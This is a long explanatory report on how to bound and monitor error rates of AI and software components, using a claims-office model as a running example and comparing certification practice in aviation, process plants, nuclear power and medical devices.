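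Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more evidence this caution requires. An assessor wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests. If she treats all failure rates as equally likely, she needs 4,602 successes in a row. If she keeps only a few coarse statements from that prior, she needs between 39,000 and 47,000. After just one failure, some sets of prior beliefs can't support the claim even with infinitely many successes.

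The 90% figure is probably the biggest weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The claims office has a similar system, a short program that blocks payments above a policy's limit, but the office has no comparable reason to trust the model's judgment about whether a treatment was necessary.

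### When test evidence misleads

All these calculations assume that the tester recognizes every error. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists perfect failure detection, with no false alarms, among the conditions required for using such formulas.

Tests of AI models often break this condition because their answer keys contain mistakes. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. If the claims office's examiners mislabel 1% of claims, a test of 1,000 claims will show about 10 false errors, along with about 3 real ones if the model's error rate is 0.28%. The office can cheaply correct most of the false errors by having a second examiner review every claim on which the model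 and the first examiner disagree, but this will miss claims that both got wrong in the same way.

A model may also have seen the test during training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular set of school mathematics questions. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of a drop. The office can test the model on claims that arrived after the vendor finished training it, and avoid sending the vendor the answers.

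Using another AI model as a judge saves labor but creates a problem when errors are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct decisions. Of the 7,000 claims that the model decides at a 70% answer rate, 20 are wrong. The judge flags 18 of these and about 70 correct ones, so the error rate looks more than four times as high as it is. The office can correct for this:

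true error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false-alarm rate)

But the correction requires a very accurate figure for the false-alarm rate. If the rate is 0.8% and the office assumes 1%, the formula gives about 4 errors a day instead of 20.

A judge is more useful for choosing what people should check. Examiners could look at the 88 flagged claims and find 18 of the day's 20 errors. They would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged claims, because language models make many of the same mistakes and the judge may miss more errors than the office thinks.

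Distribution shift can also make test evidence misleading. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that recorded cases and future cases must have identical distributions, not merely similar ones. They describe software with a maintenance mode triggered by a specific combination of inputs. The software's operating records look excellent because they don't contain that combination. A new customer whose data occasionally include it will see the software fail repeatedly. For a language model, the equivalent might be a clinic's note that reads like an instruction.

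Developers may not know what their own system depends on. In another of Ladkin and Littlewood's examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

### Getting more from each check

If labels are expensive, a tester can concentrate them where errors matter most. Suppose 500 of the office's 10,000 daily claims are large bills, and examiners recheck 200 random claims a day. About 10 of the 200 will be large bills, or 280 in four weeks. Even if all 280 were read correctly, the error rate for large bills could still be as high as 1.1% by the rule of three. That would be about five misread large bills a day, and the manager's limit is one.

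*Stratified sampling* divides the claims into groups and samples each group separately. If the examiners recheck another 100 large bills a day, they cover 3,080 in four weeks, and a clean result lowers the bound to about half a misread bill a day. To estimate the overall error rate, the office must weight each group by its real size:

errors a day = 500 × (error rate on large bills) + 9,500 × (error rate on other claims)

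*Importance sampling* extends this to individual cases. The tester picks each case with a known probability, higher for cases that seem risky, and counts each error found as 1 divided by that probability. A large bill has a 22% chance of a recheck, so an error on one counts as about 4.5 errors. An error on any other claim, with a 2% chance, counts as 50. The estimate is right on average whatever probabilities the tester chooses, as long as none is zero, but badly chosen ones make it vary widely from sample to sample. An error on a claim with a 0.1% chance of selection adds 1,000 errors to the estimate.

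Engineers also use importance sampling to make simulated cars meet dangerous situations more often. Salako and Muhammad (2026) point out in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such approaches typically need detailed data or a validated simulation.

A more ambitious idea is to forecast failures too rare to appear in the test at all. A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a harmful response to each test request, which may be tiny. They then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to estimate the highest among many more requests.

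When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk of misuse among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful as a warning before a large release but too imprecise for an error budget, since a forecast of 2 errors a day could mean anything from 0.2 to 20. The forecasts also depend on the assumptions that the trend among the worst requests continues and that later requests resemble the tested ones. Butler and Finelli's objection also applies, because accurate forecasts of rates that testers can check don't establish that forecasts of rates too low to check are accurate.

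### Checking after release

Once the system is in use, the office gets new evidence every day, but it can easily miss the model's errors. Through escalation, examiners see only the claims that the model doesn't decide, and appeals seldom reveal overpayments. The 200 random rechecks a day therefore have to include claims that the model decided by itself.

If the manager applies an ordinary 95% test to the audit results every day, she will eventually get a false alarm. *Sequential tests*, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allow for repeated checks. Suppose the office wants to know whether its error rate has risen from 0.2% to 0.6%. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each wrong decision the audit finds multiplies the score by 0.6%/0.2% = 3, and each right one multiplies it by 99.4%/99.8%, or about 0.996. If the true rate is 0.2% or lower, the chance that the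 score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often she checks.

This test is poor at detecting late changes because months of good results push the score close to zero. For permanent monitoring, the office can reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which is called a CUSUM chart. The 5% guarantee then no longer holds, but a higher alarm level makes false alarms rare. With 200 audited claims a day and an alarm level of 73,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least a year.

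At that level, the office would take about three weeks to notice a rise to 0.6% and about three days to notice a rise to 2%. In those three days it would make about 600 wrong decisions, more than its error budget for four weeks.

*Drift alarms* can react faster because they don't require the correct answers. They track measures such as the share of handwritten forms, the number of unfamiliar billing codes and the model's answer rate. If the model normally answers 6,000 of 10,000 claims, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 49, so someone should look into a drop to 5,700 the same day. Actual daily counts vary more, because Monday's claims may differ from Friday's, so the office should base its alarm limits on the variation across past days.

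These alarms produce false positives, since many changes in the claims are harmless. They also miss changes in which decisions are correct. If the insurer stops covering a treatment and nobody updates the model, the forms look the same and the model's confidence scores stay the same, but its approvals of that treatment are now wrong. Only an audit that compares decisions with current policy would find these errors.

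The provider can also change the model. The office can detect an unannounced change by running the same few hundred old claims every night and checking whether the answers vary more than usual. A new version needs a new threshold even if it is more accurate, because a score of 0.9 may correspond to a different error rate. The office can run its 20,000 labelled calibration claims through the new version and repeat the procedure that certified the old threshold. This takes little human work, because the claims need new labels only if the policies have changed.

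It is tempting to count the old version's record in favor of the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far this is justified for a car that has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the company is certain that an update made the car no less safe, it needs no more testing. If it is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million miles. At 80% it needs another 170 million, more than the original car needed, partly because nobody has stated any direct confidence that the new version meets the safety goal. (Some regulators have rules of their own for such changes.)

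### An audit plan for the claims office

The manager could combine these methods as follows, starting with the 60% answer rate that her calibration set certified:

| Check | Size | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of all decisions, by the model or by examiners | 200 a day | After 12 weeks, 23 errors or fewer support the 0.2% budget |
| Extra audit of large bills | 100 a day | After 12 weeks, 11 errors or fewer among all audited large bills support the limit of one a day |
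| Running score from the random audit | Updated daily | At 73,000, examiners take over the types of claim that caused the errors |
| Drift alarms | Every hour | The model stops deciding the unusual claims until somebody has checked a sample |
| Change of model | 20,000 labelled claims | The old version stays in use until the new one has a certified threshold |

At \$6 a recheck, the two audits cost \$1,800 a day. A second examiner reviews every apparent error.

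For each audited claim, the office should record the model version, the input, the confidence score and the type of error. Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that, for a car's safety monitor, failure logs that don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to interpret them cautiously.

The 12-week audit covers 16,800 decisions. If the office makes exactly 20 errors a day, the audit will find about 34 on average. Finding 44 or more would show with 95% confidence that the office is over budget, finding 23 or fewer would show with the same confidence that it is within budget, and anything in between would leave the question open. Even at 12 errors a day, the office has only about a 78% chance of finding 23 or fewer. To show within three months that it makes no more than 20 errors a day, the office therefore has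 to aim for about 12.

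## How do safety-critical industries certify parts that can fail?

The claims office can check a target of 0.2% within a few months, but a regulator deciding whether a new airliner may carry passengers can't do the same, because the failures that matter most are far too rare to measure by testing. Regulators still approve airliners, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, all of which contain parts that fail. These regulators differ in the target they set, whether it applies to a part, a system or a whole vehicle, what evidence they accept, and what they do when nobody knows the failure rate.

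### Aviation: the worse the effect, the rarer it must be

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from the effects of failures. Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a manufacturer works out how each function of an airliner could fail and puts each of these *failure conditions* in a severity class. The class determines how often the condition may occur, averaged over all the hours that airplanes of that type will fly:

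| Class | Typical effect | Required probability | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few serious injuries or deaths | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
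| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused 10% of them. A new design's systems should therefore cause at most one severe accident per 10 million hours. Checking that total would have meant analyzing every system together, so the regulators assumed that an airplane has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

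1/1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

*System Design and Analysis*, an older guide from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, acknowledges that the figure of 100 is arbitrary. An airplane with 300 such conditions could meet the limit for each one and still reach three times the intended total. A failure can also still happen within the limit. If airplanes of one type fly 100 million hours in all, a condition exactly at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once.

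The FAA does not treat these figures as accident-rate goals. A calculated probability below one in a billion isn't sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

The FAA prohibits any design in which the failure of a single part would be catastrophic, even if that part would fail only once in 10 billion hours and so easily meet the numerical limit. Designers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that failure is. This protects passengers against mistakes in the calculated failure rate, since nobody has observed a part for 10 billion hours.

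A "single failure" includes any group of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent, so the failures of two sensors that share a power supply may count as one. A narrow exception covers failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to argue for it. The JAA guide adds that a service record without the failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough."

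A backup doesn't help if it has already failed unnoticed. The FAA asks manufacturers to eliminate these hidden failures where practical. For those that remain, manufacturers can usually comply by keeping the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks at or below 1/1,000. If the backup is unavailable 1/1,000 of the time and the main part fails once in a million hours, both are unavailable about once in a billion hours.

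The claims office could apply the same arithmetic to the short program that blocks payments above a policy's limit. If software updates silently disable the program about once in 1,000 days, the office should test it every day with a fake claim above the limit.

### Software gets a level, not a probability

Manufacturers can often estimate how frequently a pump or circuit breaks from records of similar ones, but they can't do this for mistakes in a new program. The JAA guide says it isn't feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors that remain after development and testing. Regulators therefore use *development assurance*, which means approving a part based on how people specified, built and checked it.

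The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C. SAE International's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) explains that developers must assign a system to one of five categories by the harm its failure could cause. The corresponding software levels run from A, for catastrophic effects, to E, for none. Level A has 71 objectives, B has 69, C has 62 and D has 26. Developers must trace each requirement through the design to the code and the tests.

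The tests also become more demanding. At Level C they must run every statement in the program. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program acts only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, the tests must show this for each of those two conditions.

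Developers must carry out the planned activities and produce data showing that they have met the objectives (FAA, 2013). These data don't include a probability that the software will fail.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by members of a British government study group, reports that the Boeing 777's flight-control software had about 250,000 lines of code. Three channels ran the same program, so one bug could affect all three. The software therefore had to fail less than once in a billion hours, a rate that everyone involved agreed was impossible to measure.

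Boeing considered having separate teams write three different programs but decided against it, partly because of the research showing that such programs share faults. Three programs would also have been hard to manage and maintain. Boeing instead used different processors and different compilers, which turn source code into processor instructions. It found about 10 errors in each compiler, and none seemed to be shared. If all three channels failed, a simpler mode would connect the pilots' controls to the control surfaces without the main flight computers.

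### Process plants: a level for each safety function

In a chemical plant, a *safety function* might open a relief valve when a reactor gets too hot. Many plants follow IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which assigns each safety function a *safety integrity level*, or SIL. Suppose a reactor would overheat once every 10 years, and the operator will accept an uncontrolled overheating once every 10,000 years. The safety function can fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor overheats, which puts it at the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

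Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out the limits and the failure-free experience needed to support them at 95% confidence:

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands needed | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
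| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

The limits per demand apply to functions that act occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, and the hourly limits to functions that work continuously. Each level covers a tenfold range. A SIL 2 function, for example, fails on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands.

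These numbers apply to the whole function, including its sensors, software and valves. IEC 61508 sets no explicit numerical limit for the software alone and instead recommends development methods for each level. It treats software failures as "systematic," because a program that fails on an input will fail on it again under the same conditions.

Ladkin and Littlewood argue that a numerical limit on a safety function's failures still implies one for its software. If the function may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands and its valve accounts for 0.6 failures per 1,000, everything else, including the software, may account for only 0.4. They think demonstrating that software meets its limit should be routine, but they know of very few cases where anyone has done so adequately.

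Systematic failures still have to be described with probabilities. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a fault always causes a failure on certain inputs, but nobody knows which untested inputs those are or when one will arrive.

### The dispute over "proven in use"

A company may want to use existing software that nobody developed under IEC 61508. It can then try to show that the software is *proven in use*, meaning that its past operation is evidence enough of its reliability. Ladkin discusses a typical case. A client wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with 100 million failure-free hours in its logs, more than three times the 30 million in the table. (Ten thousand computers would take a little over a year to accumulate that many.)

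Ladkin objects that the client can't just put its hours into the formula, because the formula requires the chance of failure to be the same at every moment, whatever happened before. An operating system keeps information in memory, so its behavior can depend on everything that has happened since it was last switched on. A fairer count would treat each period from switching on to switching off as one test. But the exact sequence of inputs in such a period has probably never occurred before and may never occur again, so it is hard to show that past and future inputs have the same distribution. IEC 61508's own annex nonetheless describes the statistical approach as particularly appropriate for operating systems.

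The method works better for a program that returns to the same starting state after each use, as many reactor protection systems do. It can also work for a program that stores a few recent temperatures to detect a rapid rise. The tester then counts the whole series of temperatures as one input.

In the claims office, a model that starts afresh on every claim resembles the protection system, so its past claims can support a statistical estimate as long as new claims are similar. An agent that keeps notes from one claim to the next is more like the operating system. A mistake in its notes on Monday could affect thousands of decisions on Tuesday, so a million correct decisions might amount to only a few independent tests.

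The objection means that operating history alone doesn't justify the specific number attached to SIL 3. The history still has some value, since an operating system with 100 million trouble-free hours is surely a better choice than one that crashes every week.

### Sizewell B: a modest target and a separate backup

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the east coast of England, uses software to decide when to shut down its reactor in an emergency. In *Sizewell B*, an entry in Hansard, the UK Parliament's official record, a minister gives an assurance that inspectors would not allow the software to operate until the owner had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is the documented argument that the plant is safe enough.

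According to Littlewood and colleagues, this primary system was allowed to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. A separate secondary system used hard-wired circuits instead of software and had a limit of 1 in 10,000. Hansard (1989) records that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary system against the more likely ones.

Suppose a fault covered by both systems occurs once a year. The primary system would fail to stop the reactor about once in 1,000 years. If the secondary system failed independently, both would fail about once in 10 million years. Independence is more plausible here than for two programs because the systems use different technologies, but a fire or an error in the plant's overall design could still affect both.

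The primary system's target of no more than 1 failure in 1,000 emergencies was modest enough to test. For 99% confidence, testers need about 4,600 simulated emergencies without a failure, which take 16 days at about five minutes each. A target of 1 in 10,000 would take 160 days, and one in a billion would take more than 40,000 years. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes plans to test a representative set of the equipment with a test system from Rolls-Royce and Associates.

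The test results are reliable only if the simulation produces each kind of emergency as often as the real plant would. British inspectors therefore did not accept test results alone. They also asked for several separate kinds of support, such as evidence that the requirements were right and an independent examination of the finished software.

Kuball (2024), in slides for the operator EDF Energy, describes a similar combination of an assessment of how the manufacturer developed a device and additional checks by the plant's operator or its agent, focused on the intended use. These checks can include statistical tests. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* is a case study of such tests, based on research that Kuball and others did there between 2001 and 2007.

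Testing is a significant part of the safety justification for the protection software at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear station under construction in England, according to the regulator ONR (2024). When ONR assessed the reactor design, it also specified that independent checks should use the final version of the software.

British practice also limits the reliability an operator may claim, however strong its evidence. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the limit for software at the time was 1 failure in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower failure rate must get the rest of its protection elsewhere, for example from a simple hard-wired system.

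Such modest software is acceptable in a reactor because the reactor seldom needs an emergency shutdown and is much safer once it has shut down. An airliner in flight needs its controls all the time and can't stop until it lands. Numerical targets aren't universal even for reactors. In 1998, France had no legally binding numerical safety goals and relied mainly on design rules, such as requiring safety systems to cope with one additional failure.

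### A blood test with a published error rate

Medical regulators often approve products whose errors are common enough to measure in a trial. In July 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration approved Shield, a blood test for colorectal cancer. In a trial of 7,861 people, published that year by Chung and colleagues, the test detected 54 of 65 cancers, or 83%. It detected only 13% of advanced precancerous growths, and it gave a positive result to about 10% of people who had neither cancer nor such a growth.

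A blood test that misses one in six cancers can still be worthwhile if it reaches people who would otherwise have no screening, and people with a positive result can have a colonoscopy to check it. The same miss rate would be unacceptable in a cockpit instrument that warns of dangerous conditions. Doctors and patients can use the published figures to compare the test with the alternatives, but the figures are uncertain. They are based on only 65 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 72% to 90%.

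Rare harms are harder to measure before approval, especially for medicines. Regulators rely on reports and further studies once a product is in use, and they can change its label or withdraw it.

The four regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Target | What it applies to | Main evidence | If the rate is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | At most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and none from a single failure | Each failure condition | Failure data, analysis and tests | Development assurance, stricter for worse effects |
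| Process plants | Below 1 failure in 10 demands (SIL 1) to below 1 in 10,000 (SIL 4) | Each safety function | Hardware failure data, sometimes operating history | Recommended development methods |
| Sizewell B | 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the software, 1 in 10,000 for the backup | Each protection system | Review of the development process, independent analysis and statistical tests | A cap on claims and a hard-wired backup |
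| Blood tests | Benefits that outweigh the measured errors | The finished test in its intended users | Clinical trials | Monitoring after approval |

The claims model is most like the blood test, because the office can count its errors and publish the rate. The program that blocks excessive payments is more like a safety function in a chemical plant. (Learned components in aircraft and cars don't fit neatly into any of these regimes, and regulators are developing separate rules for them.)

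### Does a good process imply a low failure rate?

A team can meet all 71 development assurance objectives for Level A and still write a program with a dangerous fault, and nobody has a formula for converting compliance with the objectives into failures per hour. Littlewood and colleagues found no independent evidence that the objectives in DO-178B, the version of the standard then in use, were necessary or sufficient for safe software; the support for them came from practitioners' experience.

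Defenders can point to a good service record. The same study group reports that software had run for years in hundreds of aircraft without failing. The FAA says it has kept the Concorde-era numbers because safety in service remains acceptable.

This is good evidence that the whole system works, but it can't confirm the one-in-a-billion figure for a particular program. Suppose 1,000 airplanes each fly 4,000 hours a year for 20 years, and their software never fails. By the rule of three, the software's failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 27 million hours, almost 40 times the limit. The record is also unavailable when the software is being approved, because it accumulates only after the airplanes enter service.

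Records from older programs are available in time to certify a new one, but Littlewood and colleagues consider them fairly weak evidence about it. The new program will have features of its own, and the development process will probably have changed. It is also hard to tell how much of the good record comes from that process and how much from backups, skilled crews and accident investigations, so an industry that copied only the process shouldn't expect the same results.

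The study group recommends combining process evidence with other kinds of evidence and setting targets low enough to demonstrate. That is sensible advice for a reactor with a hard-wired backup, but aviation can't fully follow it because flight controls have to work continuously.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A severity class can be wrong if the assumptions behind it are wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

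According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", assuming that pilots would recognize the problem and respond correctly. A major condition may occur at most once in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures doesn't apply to it. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the limit would have been 10,000 times as strict, and the design could not have depended on one sensor.

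Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the movement of the stabilizer. A real sensor failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude, so pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. A 2020 report by a US House committee describes a Boeing test pilot who took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended activation in a simulator, compared with the four seconds usually assumed, and found the result catastrophic.

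In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight repeatedly triggered MCAS. The crew countered it more than 20 times before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. On the same airplane's previous flight, another crew had faced the same fault and landed safely with the help of an extra pilot in the cockpit. The assumption about pilots was therefore sometimes right, but it wasn't reliable enough for a fault that could cause a crash.

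The FAA responded with a directive reminding pilots of the correct procedure. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The airplanes kept flying, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157 people. That crew did switch off the stabilizer's electric motor, as the procedure required, but apparently couldn't move the stabilizer by hand and switched the motor back on.

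Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors' readings, disables MCAS if they disagree and prevents repeated activation. Congress also changed the certification law in 2020 to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume, and the FAA's 2024 guidance implements that change. Manufacturers that rely on a crew's response must now verify that the airplane provides the necessary indications, that pilots will recognize them and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all.

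One remaining weakness is that analysts are allowed to assume pilots will respond correctly to a problem if they can recognize it and the response isn't too much work. The FAA allows this because it still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. Realistic simulator tests are therefore very important.

Unlike the FAA, the claims office can measure how reliably people catch errors. If staff catch nine out of ten misreadings during the two-day hold on large bills, only one a day gets through. If they grow careless and catch only half, five a day will get through, even though the model is no worse. The office could detect this change by planting errors, like those that keep examiners alert.

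## How are learned components being approved?

Aviation regulators approve hardware largely on its failure rates and software largely on the process used to develop it. Neither method suits a trained model, such as a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image. The network can get the runway's position wrong even when the camera, processor and code all work as designed, so hardware failure rates don't predict the error and a code review won't reveal it.

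Development assurance also relies on written requirements, but nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a runway looks like, so the training images have to serve as part of the specification. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), add that engineers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers inside the network. The usual measures of test coverage also lose their meaning. Ordinary software needs many tests to exercise every statement and decision, but a neural network computes every neuron for every input, so a single image can produce 100% coverage.

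### Aviation: from test scores to failure probabilities

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a way around this problem in March 2024, in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning. The paper, which is early guidance and not law, covers models that assist people or work alongside them. It describes how a developer might turn test results into the failure probabilities that a safety assessment needs.

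Suppose a camera system shows pilots the runway's position during the approach. With illustrative numbers, the main steps are:

1. The developer lists the ways the system can fail. It might find no runway, or it might show one in the wrong place. The dangerous failure here is a position more than 10 meters off, with no warning.
2. The developer picks a metric that matches this hazard. Average error won't do, since an average of 2 meters can hide an occasional error of 50. The share of images with an error above 10 meters is better. In a test on 100,000 new images, it is 0.1%.
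3. The developer adds a margin for the *generalization gap*, the difference between the error rate on the available data and the rate on new data. If the test images were independent, 100 errors in 100,000 would support a rate of 0.12% with 95% confidence. Images from one approach look alike, though, so the developer uses 0.2%.
4. The developer works out what the surrounding software does to that rate. A filter that discards implausible jumps in position might catch nine errors in ten, leaving 0.02%.
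5. The developer compares the result with the safety target. At 100 images per approach and one approach per two-hour flight, the system shows 0.01 badly wrong positions per flight hour, or one in 100 hours. If such an error counts as a major failure, the limit is one in 100,000 hours.

The network is right on 99.9% of images, but the system's error rate is still 1,000 times its target. The developer could meet the target by checking the network's output against satellite navigation, if that check misses at most one in 1,000 of the network's errors. A second network trained on the same images would be a worse choice because it might make the same errors. EASA warns that duplicating a function helps only if the copies' errors are uncorrelated, and it tells developers to check this.

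EASA also lets developers derive the margin in step 3 from the model's complexity instead of from held-out data. This rarely helps for large networks, because the classical formulas often give an upper limit above 100%.

The method's weakest point is probably the filter. If a wet runway causes the network to give wrong positions for ten seconds, those positions agree and the filter passes them all. The margin is also an average over all conditions, so an airport where pilots land into the evening sun could have far more errors than the calculation suggests. EASA tells developers to find the conditions where errors cluster and handle them separately, for instance by prohibiting use in low sun. It concedes in a footnote that connecting machine learning probabilities with safety analysis is challenging and needs more research.

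### Staying inside the operational domain

The test results apply only within the system's *operational domain*, the stated conditions in which it is allowed to operate. EASA expects developers to monitor for inputs outside this domain and to give the system a safe response to them, such as alerting the crew and removing the runway symbol.

Monitoring is easy when the domain consists of a few numbers. For example, a program can check that the airplane is below 3,000 feet and descending at a normal angle. It is much harder to tell whether an image falls outside the range of the training images. EASA suggests using a second program to look for unfamiliar inputs, but that program will have its own error rate.

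After approval, the developer has to keep recording data and set thresholds in advance for deciding when the original assumptions no longer hold. These requirements are much like the claims office's drift alarms and audits.

EASA will also initially reject any application with a machine-learning item at assurance level A or B, the levels for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting some of its hardest objectives. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), researchers have fitted machine learning into conventional assurance up to Level C for some uses, such as reading runway signs, but standard methods are insufficient above that. For Level A, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a structured safety argument for a system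 that lines an aircraft up with the runway.

### Proposals, drafts and one pilot project

EASA has since begun to turn the guidance into rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, from November 2025, keeps the restriction to systems that assist people (Level 1) or cooperate with them (Level 2). The notice covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. The comment period ended in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

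The Concept Paper now goes further than the rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3, where the responsible person may be far away or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of the opening chapters, describes a new credit for "net safety benefit." If a system is shown to make flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance by one level, though never where a failure would be catastrophic. Traditional certification gives no credit for accidents a system prevents. The idea is reasonable, but it makes approval depend on an estimate of accidents that didn't happen, which is usually harder to check than a count of failures.

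Industry and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are also writing a shared standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) restrict its first edition to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and to Level C or below. Their target was June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed a draft, with a target of December 31.

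The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out principles instead of detailed rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how the agency applied its approach to a Collins Aerospace tool that recommends cruising altitudes. In the tool, a small neural network replaced an algorithm that needed too much computing power. The tool only advises, so it needed Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Collins submitted the network's operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed in writing on what evidence would count. The tool was a good first case because the old algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, whereas someone has to label every runway image.

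The FAA mainly objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers work and not on how the finished model performs. The agency wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the domain. That seems right, because little evidence connects a good development process with a low failure rate, even for ordinary software.

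### Medicine: a measured error rate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a model without an explanation of its errors if a study has counted them. Most AI devices reach the market through *clearance*, which requires the maker to show that the device is about as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. A device with no similar predecessor can go through a fuller review called De Novo.

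The FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, through its De Novo route in 2018. The software checks retinal photographs for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. Abràmoff and colleagues tested it at ten primary-care sites against the judgment of experts who had more detailed images. It gave a result for 819 of 852 people (96%) and prompted for better photographs of the rest.

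The device detected more than mild disease in 173 of the 198 people who had it, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 people who did not, a specificity of 90%. Both figures exceeded the goals set in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, though the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, about 82% to 92%, includes values below the goal.

A clinic can use these numbers to work out what a result means for its own patients. About 24% of the people in the study had the disease, and 73% of the positive results were right. In a clinic where 10% of patients have it, only 48% of positive results would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity. That rate may still be acceptable, because the next step is an appointment with an eye specialist. The 13% of cases that the device misses are more worrying, because those patients go home reassured.

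### What happens after clearance

Sensitivity and specificity can also change from one place to another. In 2021, Aaron Lee and colleagues ran seven retinal screening algorithms from five companies on images of nearly 24,000 US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Not all of the algorithms had FDA clearance, and the researchers didn't reveal which company had which result, so the results can't be matched to particular products. They still show how much products for the same task can differ on ordinary clinical images.

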